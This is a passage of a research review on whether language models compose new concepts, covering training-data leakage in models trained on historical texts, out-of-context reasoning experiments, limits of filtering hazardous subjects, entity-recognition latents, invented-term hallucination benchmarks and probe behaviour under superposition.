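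They therefore also asked models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when each happened. A strict score required the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. A relaxed score didn't require the year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before cut-off, strict | Before cut-off, relaxed | After cut-off, strict | After cut-off, relaxed |
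|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (1930) | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The leakage rates are low, but the models also failed to recall most events from before their cut-offs. TypewriterLM's answers were correct under relaxed scoring for about a fifth of these earlier events. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its training text covered about 3% of the later events (author's arithmetic). The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and so are harder to recall, or lower, because a model can guess a correct detail.

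Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and the likely source was a volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*. The series began in 1882, and the library catalogue listed later volumes under that date too, so they passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that started in 1789.

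Modern text can also enter after the main training. When Levine and colleagues trained talkie to hold conversations, they used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and they acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building every training answer from the words of an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", but modern models still helped write and select some of the questions.

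### Why leaks spoil a claim of discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of composition, because no author before the cut-off had put the parts together. But a single misdated physics journal volume in the training data could contain the theory, and the model's answer would look the same whether it derived or recalled the theory.

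A leak can do damage even if it leaves out most of the answer. Talkie's training text ends before the 1942 patent for xerography, the dry copying process behind the photocopier. Books from before 1931 discuss static electricity, powders and light-sensitive materials, and the difficult step is to think of combining them to copy a page. A single leaked sentence about copying documents with an electric charge would supply that step, and so would a researcher who asked whether static electricity could be used to copy documents.

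Before claiming that a model has discovered an idea, researchers would need to search the corpus for it and retrain the model without any source whose date is doubtful. If the retrained model no longer produces the idea, the removed sources probably leaked it. Leakage matters much less when a model fails, since extra information should only have made the task easier.

### What TimeCapsule wrote about computers

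Models trained on old texts can also produce answers that look like composition but may not be. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and gave it terms for modern inventions. It responded to "computer" by writing about an enlarged right lung "infiltrated with pus", and to "internet" by writing about the sea and its "great enemy".

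The paper interprets the lung as a logical inference from Victorian ideas. It proposes a chain from "computer" to calculation, statistics, statistics about death, and finally diseased lungs. It bases this chain on how people used the word "computation" at the time, but does not show that the model followed it.

A simpler explanation is that the model drifted into medical text, which makes up 7% of its documents. In the recall test by Luo and colleagues, a version of TimeCapsule got no historical event right by the strict standard, so there is little reason to expect it to work out a meaning by reasoning. "Computer" was also already an English word for a person who calculates, and a model composing the meaning from "compute" should have arrived at that one.

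Researchers could test the proposed chain by retraining the model without the tables of death statistics. The explanation would be more plausible if the model stopped mentioning lungs in its answers about computers but still mentioned them in its answers about invented words. Measuring how often the model mentions lungs in response to prompts unrelated to calculation would also help.

### Naming a city from its distances

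Deletion removes direct statements but can leave indirect evidence spread over many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can piece such evidence together, which the paper calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model infers a fact from many observations, and out-of-context because those observations appear in its training data, not in the prompt.

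The best-known experiment in "Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with made-up names, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no training document included this fact. One distance places the city on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually narrows this to two points, and a third can decide between them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't name a close neighbour, and added small errors to the distances.

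When asked for the city's name, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. The training documents contained no such questions.

The other four tasks used the same principle, with numbers or code in place of distances.

| Task | What each training document contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
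|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Tosses of a named coin | How often it lands heads | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned towards the right answer |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, here "divide by 3 and round down" | Stated most simple rules, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Which two rules produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
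| Parity | Whether the sum of several named variables is odd or even | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

A model can sometimes give a correct answer by luck, for example if it often writes "x + 14" when someone asks for a rule. For most questions, the team therefore measured a baseline by asking about one function and checking how often the model gave the rule for a different one. If the model had learned only the list of 19 rules and not which name belonged to which rule, it would score 1 in 19 on both the real test and the baseline. GPT-3.5 beat the baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the team tested both.

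The team also included up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning, and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned model worked out the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling individual distances and solving the problem when asked.

However, the model attached a new name to Paris, a concept it had read about many times, so the experiment shows that it can infer an unstated fact, not that it can build a concept without instances. The experiments with functions come closer to showing that second ability. The models also did well on rules with large random constants, such as "add 883", which are unlikely to appear often in ordinary text. But these rules are only modestly new, because they put a new constant into an old operation.

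### Combining facts from separate documents

A composed concept often needs two facts, and no single document contains both. For example, to answer the question about food in City 50337, the model had to connect the city's identity, which it inferred during fine-tuning, to French cooking, which it had read about in its original training. GPT-3.5 gave the right food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries.

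The model did much worse when it had learned both facts during fine-tuning. Each document in the functions task described one function, so applying one function to the output of another required two separately learned rules. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such combinations for eight of the functions and tested it on the rest. It beat the baseline by only 6% on these combinations and by 20% on adding and subtracting functions. The researchers describe this ability as weak but statistically significant.

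In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could connect a description of a behaviour to examples of it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions and answers about three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

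The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for that chatbot's name and behaviour. GPT-4o identified Pangolin more often than it did without the conversation. It failed to identify the other two, and conversations full of vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour, but they could do that from the conversation alone.

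Pangolin and Albatross come from a paper published in 2023, so GPT-4o may have been trained on text about them before the experiment. That earlier training probably doesn't explain the result, because versions of the models without the extra training could not name the chatbots.

A second experiment put both kinds of information in the training data. The researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on answers in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A model previously trained on the descriptions learned this pattern more strongly than one that had not seen them. Imran and colleagues take this as evidence that facts from earlier training can affect what a model learns from later examples.

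So these models could combine separately learned facts, but unreliably, and most easily when one of the facts was already familiar. The results probably understate what current systems can do, because the models all date from 2024 or earlier and Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models write out their reasoning. The task is easier for a model that can first write "City 50337 is Paris" and then use that sentence.

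### Filtering hazardous subjects

Treutlein and colleagues designed the city experiment as a harmless version of the problem developers face after removing a dangerous fact from training data. The distances represent the indirect evidence that a filter can leave behind, for instance in descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures.

They thought models of the time were unlikely to infer a real hazard from such evidence, because doing so would require much more complex reasoning than naming a city. The training data they used also consisted entirely of relevant clues. In an ordinary corpus, the clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents, though the greater variety might help the model learn.

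The deletion experiment gives a rough estimate of how much can survive a careful filter. If chance is 20%, the models trained without "a beautiful five days" kept a little over half of the full model's advantage over guessing (author's arithmetic). This figure may not apply to a dangerous method, which has many steps that must all be right. Specialist knowledge may also depend on a few documents, whereas grammar has abundant support throughout a corpus.

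A developer can also delete related material, but has to know which material matters. Misra and Mahowald would have wasted their effort if they had deleted only the phrases that most resembled the target. A very wide filter would also remove a lot of legitimate science and make the model less useful. Even excluding everything after a certain year let some later text through, because some library dates were wrong.

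Users can also supply what the developer removed. The old-text models had no information about computers, but they wrote a few short programs after seeing examples in the prompt. Someone with a document about the hazardous subject could likewise include it in the prompt. Filtering is therefore more useful against people who have little information of their own.

To check that a filter worked, the developer needs to test the trained model, and preferably compare it with one trained on the unfiltered data. The tests should include tasks that depend on the missing knowledge as well as direct questions, since a model may be able to use a fact without stating it. None of the experiments described here removed a hazardous subject from the full training data of a large model, so we can't tell from them how well such a filter would work.

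### Do models stay within their training distribution?

Some researchers think that no language model can produce anything truly new. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that a model can only recombine or interpolate between patterns in its training data. By their definition, a task lies beyond the model's "novelty horizon" if it meets any of three conditions:

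1. It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
2. It requires causal reasoning that the model has not learned from correlations in text.
3. It concerns something that first became known after the training data ends.

They predict that performance declines gradually inside the horizon and collapses beyond it, and that more data, larger models or better prompts won't help.

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with no negative weights. This is a much tighter limit than it sounds. Suppose that each object has two coordinates, one for whether it is counterfeit and one for whether it is a scarf. Training covers an ordinary watch at (0, 0), a counterfeit watch at (1, 0) and an ordinary scarf at (0, 1). Their averages fill a triangle, and a counterfeit scarf, at (1, 1), lies outside it. To reach that point, a model has to add and subtract:

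counterfeit scarf = counterfeit watch + ordinary scarf − ordinary watch

The minus sign means this is not an average, yet image networks trained on varied combinations came close to this kind of arithmetic. A real model has thousands of coordinates, and whether an example lies inside the hull depends on how the researcher chooses them. Taken literally, however, the first condition puts simple recombination beyond the horizon, although the paper elsewhere counts recombination among the things models can do.

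Whether the argument fits the evidence depends on the version. If a model can only handle cases that lie between its training examples, then "a beautiful five days" is a counterexample, because deleting every detected instance lowered the score from 70% to 47%, a substantial loss but not a collapse. If recombining learned parts also counts as staying within the training data, the experiment fits the argument, but so would any composed concept, so the argument gives no reason to think that a model couldn't understand a counterfeit scarf.

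The third condition has more support. Models trained on old text did assign lower probability to later events, and they solved few programming problems. Their successes relied on examples in the prompt, which supplied information from after the cut-off. A defender of the theory could also argue that one correct program in 100 attempts is not reliable performance. But the condition covers everything that became known after a date, so it does not distinguish events that nobody could have foreseen from ideas that follow from what people already knew. General relativity is an interesting test for this reason.

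Kimuya and colleagues support their theory with an experiment on a short circuit protected by diodes. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program to generate realistic measurements, and compared the results with measurements from a real circuit. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance agreed almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. In the real data, the error was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because instruments are noisy. Giving the model the full experimental procedure didn't produce realistic data either, because the voltages stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the diodes change the circuit's behaviour.

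These serious mistakes are a good reason not to accept generated data as measurements, but they are weaker evidence for a permanent limit. The near-perfect agreement arose because the program calculated one quantity from the others, and a student who forgot to add measurement noise would get the same result. The authors also tested only one kind of circuit, which they chose because they thought it met all three conditions, so the experiment cannot show which condition caused the failure.

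The theory is most convincing about facts that the training data doesn't imply, such as last year's seizures of counterfeit scarves. Similarly, nobody can derive the exact noise of a particular sensor from a general account of diodes, so someone has to measure the circuit. The paper also claims that a model cannot recognise when it lacks such information, and researchers can test that claim separately.

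## Does a model register that it has never met a thing?

If a model's activations showed which phrases were absent from its training text, researchers could look for composed concepts without searching that text. They would look for phrases that the model handles correctly but that its activations mark as new. Most research on such signals concerns names, because a name usually reveals little about what it refers to, and a model that can't recall anything about it has to decline to answer or make something up. In this section, an observed instance is any occurrence of the name or phrase in the training text.

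### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

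They then recorded the activation at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to split it into latents. For every latent in every layer, they calculated a score:

separation = share of known names on which the latent is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

To find latents for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and kept the lowest of the four scores, so a latent that only responded to famous songs would score badly. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. They then picked the highest-scoring latent for each order of subtraction, one for known names and one for unknown names.

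The best latents were in the middle layers. Scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name latent is in layer 13 and the unknown-name latent is in layer 15. The team found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name latent was active on "Michael Joordan", on the film title "20 Angry Men" and on the Beatles song title "Turquoise Submarine". The two titles are interesting because their words are common and only the combination is unfamiliar. However, they are hand-picked and both distort famous titles, so the latent might respond to close matches with famous titles rather than to novelty in general.

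The improbability of words doesn't explain the latents' activity. Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on a large sample of web text and compared each latent's activity with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were all below 0.07.

A bigger difficulty is what "unknown" means here. The team tested whether the model could recall facts, not whether its training text contained the name. Every name came from Wikidata, so the training text probably mentioned many of the "unknown" players at least once. A test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended came closer to testing novelty:

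| Model | Known-name latent active | Unknown-name latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The unknown-name latent did not activate on between a quarter and a half of the new songs. Some of these may share a title with an older song, but a researcher still couldn't treat a lack of activation as evidence that a name appeared in the model's training data.

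### Amplifying the latents

To test whether the latents affect answers, the team added a multiple of the latent's direction d to the activation:

new activation = activation + α × d

They used Google's chat version of Gemma, which sometimes declines to answer for lack of information. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation.

When the team amplified the unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the known-name latent reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the team amplified the known-name latent. When the team altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals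 became much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and amplifying the known-name latent didn't reduce refusals at all in Llama.

The researchers found these latents in the base model, which Google had not yet trained on when to decline. They infer that the later training used a distinction the model already had.

They also studied how the latents might work. Certain attention heads copy facts from a name to the point where the model writes its answer. For the song "Boombastic", one such head promoted the words "Jamaican" and "reggae". These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name latent reduced that weight even for known names, so the latent may block the retrieval of facts. In Gemma 2 9B, though, the top unknown-name latent reduced the weight reliably more than a random latent did in only one of ten comparisons.

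Amplifying the latents only slightly changed Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When the team asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### The latents at ordinary strength

Steering with a vector twice as long as the activation may produce effects that the latent never has in normal use. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the same two latents in Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that the latents separate known names from unknown ones. When one name of each kind is picked at random, the known-name latent ranks the pair correctly about 87% of the time and the unknown-name latent about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Strongly amplifying the unknown-name latent also raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions.

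Next, they set the unknown-name latent to a high but normal value, near the top 5% of the values it takes on its own. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value beyond the normal range raised them by 12 points, compared with 46 for the original method, which also changes the tokens after the name.

Che and Li then swapped the latents' values between matched questions. Across 148 pairs, the model declined about 28 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying in the opposite direction removed 7%. The same swaps with the known-name latent reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was reliably different from zero. Setting a different direction, one for refusing instructions, to an ordinary value raised such refusals by 29 percentage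 points, so the method can detect effects at normal strength.

Che and Li compared pairs of questions that used a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Over 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the value of the known-name latent. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value didn't raise it. The latent therefore tracks how familiar a name is, but doesn't carry what the model needs to answer.

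A researcher can still use the latents to detect unfamiliar names, since detection doesn't require the model to rely on the latents. But Ferrando's team presented them as a key part of how a model decides whether to answer, and the swaps give that claim little support. Che and Li also cite Galeone and colleagues, who found that the directions for detecting invented names can differ from those that control refusal.

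### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers an explanation of refusal that doesn't require a signal for novelty. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, a state for known entities suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The invented name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate that state, so the model declines. When the researchers activated that state artificially, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess.

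On this account, the model only has to fail to recognise Batkin, not register that it has never met him. It could fail in the same way with a person whom its training text mentioned twice. Recognition can also wrongly suppress the refusal when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes something up.

"Counterfeit scarf" consists of two familiar words, so recognizing them might suppress a refusal even if the phrase is new to the model. That would be useful when the model can answer a question from the meanings of the two words, but harmful when the question is about how many counterfeit scarves customs seized last year. This is speculation, since Anthropic's examples are names of people and its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

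How often a model refuses also depends on how its developers trained it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that some models often answer "unknown" when asked about obscure names, while others always produce a confident biography. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models declined far fewer questions about unknown individuals when their training data contained strong misleading correlations. So whether a model refuses or answers is weak evidence of whether a name is new to it, and an answer is weaker evidence than a refusal.

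### Estimating frequency from the model

If activations reflect how often a model read something, a researcher might estimate the frequency without seeing the corpus. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". A model computes "trumpet" through many layers, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

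object activation ≈ W × subject activation + b

W and b are the same for every musician. The team fitted them on eight examples for each of 25 relations. They tested the fit by using the formula to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" to try to make the model name the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that worked.

They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. The average count for a relation correlated strongly with its causality score (0.82), more so than the count of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations typically scored above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. How far training had progressed made no difference. These are correlations from three models, so the thresholds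 may not hold for others.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a program to predict frequency from the quality of the linear formula, the model's accuracy, and the probability the model gave to the right answer. They tested the program on relations it hadn't seen, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. It was right about 70% of the time for the frequency of the object, around 30 percentage points better than without the linear measures. For how often the subject and object occurred together, it barely beat guessing the average.

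The program also worked on a second model. Fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it was right about objects 65% of the time, compared with 42% without the linear measures and 31% for guessing the average. In the other direction it did worse, with 49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives. Individual estimates could be far off:

| Fact | Estimated count of the object | True count |
|---|---|---|
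| Menangle Park is in Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The estimates for Diana differ by a factor of about 44 depending on which son the researchers asked about.

This method would help most with models whose developers publish the weights but not the corpus. A researcher could choose words that are almost certainly common in the corpus, so that unfamiliarity with the individual words wouldn't explain a failure on their combination. A tenfold error in estimating a word's frequency matters little if the word occurs millions of times. It matters more when estimating how often two words should appear together by chance, because that calculation multiplies their frequencies. If both frequencies are off by a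 factor of ten in the same direction, an estimate of two co-occurrences could mean 0.02 or 200 (author's arithmetic).

The method can't show that a combination is absent from the training data. Merullo's team left out items with fewer than two occurrences, so their program never had to distinguish zero from a few. The method also depends on relations with many examples, such as countries and their capitals, and "counterfeit" doesn't belong to an obvious one.

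A good linear formula may even make a model more likely to invent answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on made-up subjects for 15 relations and found that they invented answers more often when the relation was more linear. This may be because the formula produces a result for any activation, including that of a name nobody has used, though the paper doesn't claim direct evidence of this mechanism.

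### Sixty thousand invented names

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how 21 models respond to names and terms that probably don't exist. They built over 60,000 of these from real ones. To make a term, they replaced half the words of a real term with words from other terms, or with blends such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". To make a name, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma v1.7, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, though the corpus could still describe the same things in other words. OLMo-7B was trained on Dolma, but for the other models it was a stand-in for their training data.

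The four kinds of question covered whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply was an abstention. Six core models answered questions about the full set, and on average they gave substantive answers to 33.4% of the questions about meaning and 16.2% of those about existence. Over all four kinds, Gemma 3 12B gave substantive answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%.

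Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when the question presupposes that the thing exists. That is plausible, but a model may also answer a question about meaning because it can sometimes infer the meaning from the term's parts. Questions about dates help separate these explanations, because they also presuppose existence, but a term's parts almost never contain a date. The table gives the percentage of substantive answers on a sample of 1,060 invented terms.

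| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 55 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Llama models often explained a term but seldom dated it, as expected if they were inferring its meaning from its parts. GPT-OSS gave dates as often as meanings, so it was inventing much of the time. The comparison isn't decisive, because Jung and Gonen point out that a date question allows a narrower range of answers, which may make it easier to decline. Questions about place are less useful because one of them asks where the term is commonly used, and a model can answer "in medicine" from the words alone.

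### Explaining a phrase and inventing facts about it

Jung and Gonen define any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination. This makes scoring simple, but it fails for "levamisole dermatitis", one of their invented terms. Levamisole is a drug against parasitic worms, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has composed it correctly. Doctors have reported skin damage in people who used cocaine mixed with levamisole, so the training text may describe something very similar under another name. But if the model adds that a dermatologist identified the condition in 1974, it has made that up.

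The same distinction applies to other phrases in the benchmark, though some have no meaning to work out:

| Invented phrase | What follows from the parts | What would be invention |
|---|---|---|
| Levamisole dermatitis | Skin inflammation linked to the drug | The year of its discovery |
| Dock Hill miners' strike | Miners at a place called Dock Hill stopped work | The cause, the date and who won |
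| Urodynamic carotid stenosis | Little, since it joins a test of urine flow to a narrowed artery in the neck | A fluent definition |
| Airsicol | At most, that it sounds like a medicine | What it treats |

Even explaining the strike takes care, because the explanation should say what the phrase would refer to without claiming that the strike took place, just as someone can describe a counterfeit scarf without claiming that anyone has made one. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave another name for the disaster.

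"Levamisole dermatitis" comes from a set of about 28,000 terms that Jung and Gonen built from medical vocabulary. On this set, the six core models gave a meaning 37% of the time and a date 19% of the time (author's arithmetic). The dates are almost certainly invented. Some of the meanings are soundly composed from the term's words and others are false, but the scores don't show how many there are of each.

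The scoring was more lenient than the rule. Under the judge's instructions, an answer could count as abstention if it expressed enough uncertainty, and a more detailed version listed breaking a term into parts and guessing as one form of abstention. So a model could write "This isn't a standard term, but it suggests skin inflammation caused by levamisole" and count as abstaining. The same explanation without the caveat would probably count as hallucination. The benchmark therefore measures caution as well as invention, and a sound composition can be scored as either abstention or hallucination.

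Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained false or made-up claims about related things. So to detect composition, a researcher would have to score each claim in an answer separately, asking whether a careful reader could infer it from the concept's parts.

### Telling unseen from rare

Jung and Gonen also compared the invented phrases with real ones, both rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented phrases correlated strongly with those on rare phrases (0.755) and weakly with those on common ones (0.322). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare phrases, for example by questioning the term or asking for context. When they abstained on common phrases, they more often treated the thing as real and replied that it had no date or place.

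This is an advantage for Jung and Gonen, because invented phrases can stand in for rare ones in safety tests, but it is a problem for detecting composed concepts. If a model treats "levamisole dermatitis" much as it treats a real condition with ten mentions, its abstention doesn't show whether the phrase appeared in its training data. The correlation doesn't prove that invented and rare phrases are indistinguishable, though, because it compares average rates, and two rates can rise together while one stays higher. It also doesn't show how accurately individual phrases could be sorted into invented and rare.

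Names mentioned a few times in training may also be hard to tell apart from names never mentioned. Bordt and Pawelczyk's results suggest that a few exposures have little lasting effect on a model's answers, so they may hardly change its activations either. If so, signals that track what the model can recall would separate familiar names from obscure ones but would not identify the names that never appeared in its training data.

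Distinguishing an unfamiliar combination from unfamiliar parts looks more feasible. Ferrando's unknown-name latent was active on "Turquoise Submarine" and also on "Anthon", an unfamiliar city name containing no familiar words, so its activity alone doesn't show whether the parts are unfamiliar or only their combination is. But a researcher can test the parts separately. If a model correctly answers questions about levamisole and about dermatitis, and its activations mark only the combination as unfamiliar, then a correct explanation of the combination is a good candidate for composition.

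It is unclear whether the latents would work on ordinary descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues selected them on proper names and rejected any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. New combinations of common words occur throughout ordinary text, so a latent that activated on all of them might have failed that filter. The unknown-name latent may therefore not activate on "counterfeit scarf" even if the phrase never appeared in the model's training text. A fair test would use pairs of phrases with similar parts, one missing from the corpus and the other present a few times, in a model such as OLMo, whose training text is searchable.

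## Do probes and sparse autoencoders recognise concepts in new combinations?

To look for "counterfeit scarf" in a model's activations, a researcher fits a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on other passages, perhaps about counterfeit watches and genuine scarves. The tool may fail on the new combination even if the model handles it well, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the concept. In this section, an observed instance is a passage about the combination in the data used to fit the tool, whether or not the phrase appeared in the language model's own training data.

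### More concepts than dimensions

A common simplification treats an activation as a sum of the directions of the concepts that are present:

y = Wz = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

Here y is the activation, each z is the strength of one concept (zero if it is absent), and each w, a column of the matrix W, is that concept's direction. In superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, so many different lists of strengths produce the same activation. Recovering z from y therefore requires an extra assumption, usually that only a few concepts are present at once.

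This sum, unlike the formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted, doesn't record which concepts belong together, so a counterfeit watch next to a genuine scarf gives the same total as a genuine watch next to a counterfeit scarf. The sum is still enough to show how a probe goes wrong.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and have to hold three concepts, whose directions are spaced evenly around a circle:

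- "counterfeit": w₁ = (1, 0)
- "watch": w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- "scarf": w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A researcher fits a probe for "counterfeit" on two passages, one about a counterfeit watch and one that mentions a genuine watch and a genuine scarf. A maximum-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from both passages' activations, here halfway between them. Its score for an activation (y₁, y₂) is y₁ + y₂/√3, and a positive score means "counterfeit". The table gives its scores for the two fitting passages and two new ones (author's arithmetic).

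| Passage | Sum | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit watch (fitted) | w₁ + w₂ | (1/2, √3/2) | 1 |
| Genuine watch and genuine scarf (fitted) | w₂ + w₃ | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Counterfeit scarf (new) | w₁ + w₃ | (1/2, −√3/2) | 0 |
| Counterfeit scarf, with "scarf" twice as strong (new) | w₁ + 2w₃ | (0, −√3) | −1 |

The counterfeit scarf lands exactly on the boundary. If the passage focuses on the scarf, making "scarf" twice as strong as "counterfeit", the probe classifies the scarf as genuine. This happens because the score simplifies to z₁ − z₃ when the three directions are substituted into it. In the fitting data a scarf appeared only when nothing was counterfeit, so a scarf counts in the score as evidence that the goods are genuine.

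Also fitting the probe on a counterfeit scarf would move the boundary to y₁ = −1/4 and put all four passages on the correct side. But the new probe would fail once "scarf" was three times as strong as "counterfeit". No linear probe can be right for every strength in this example. The three directions add up to zero, so the weights a probe gives the three concepts must also add up to zero. A positive weight on "counterfeit" therefore requires a negative weight on "watch" or "scarf", and the probe will miss "counterfeit" when that other concept is strong enough.

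A different kind of decoder gets both new passages right. It looks for at most two concepts, with strengths of zero or more, whose directions add up to the activation. For (1/2, −√3/2), the only solution is "counterfeit" and "scarf", each at strength 1, since any other pair would need a negative amount of "watch". For (0, −√3), it is "counterfeit" at 1 and "scarf" at 2. The decoder needs the limit of two concepts because "counterfeit" at 2, "watch" at 1 and "scarf" at 2 would also add up to the first activation. If a passage contained all three concepts in equal strength, the activation would be (0, 0) and the decoder would find nothing.

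### How many dimensions are enough?

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so their directions interfere much less than three directions in a plane. The theory of compressed sensing, which engineers developed for reconstructing signals from few measurements, describes how many dimensions a decoder needs. With m concepts, of which at most k are present at once, the requirements grow roughly like this:

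nonlinear decoding: k × ln(m/k)

linear decoding: (k² ÷ ln k) × ln(m/k)

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, calculate how many dimensions a decoder would need if 100 out of a million concepts were present at once. A nonlinear decoder would need about 920 and a linear one about 20,000. A typical Transformer's activation has 4,096, which is more than enough for the nonlinear decoder but far too few for the linear one.

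The linear requirement is larger because interference accumulates. A probe for "counterfeit" also responds slightly to every other concept present. If 100 concepts are present and their combined effect must stay below some tolerance, the probe's response to each must be below a hundredth of that tolerance. Making the directions so nearly perpendicular requires many more dimensions. A nonlinear decoder can identify which concepts are present and subtract their effects.

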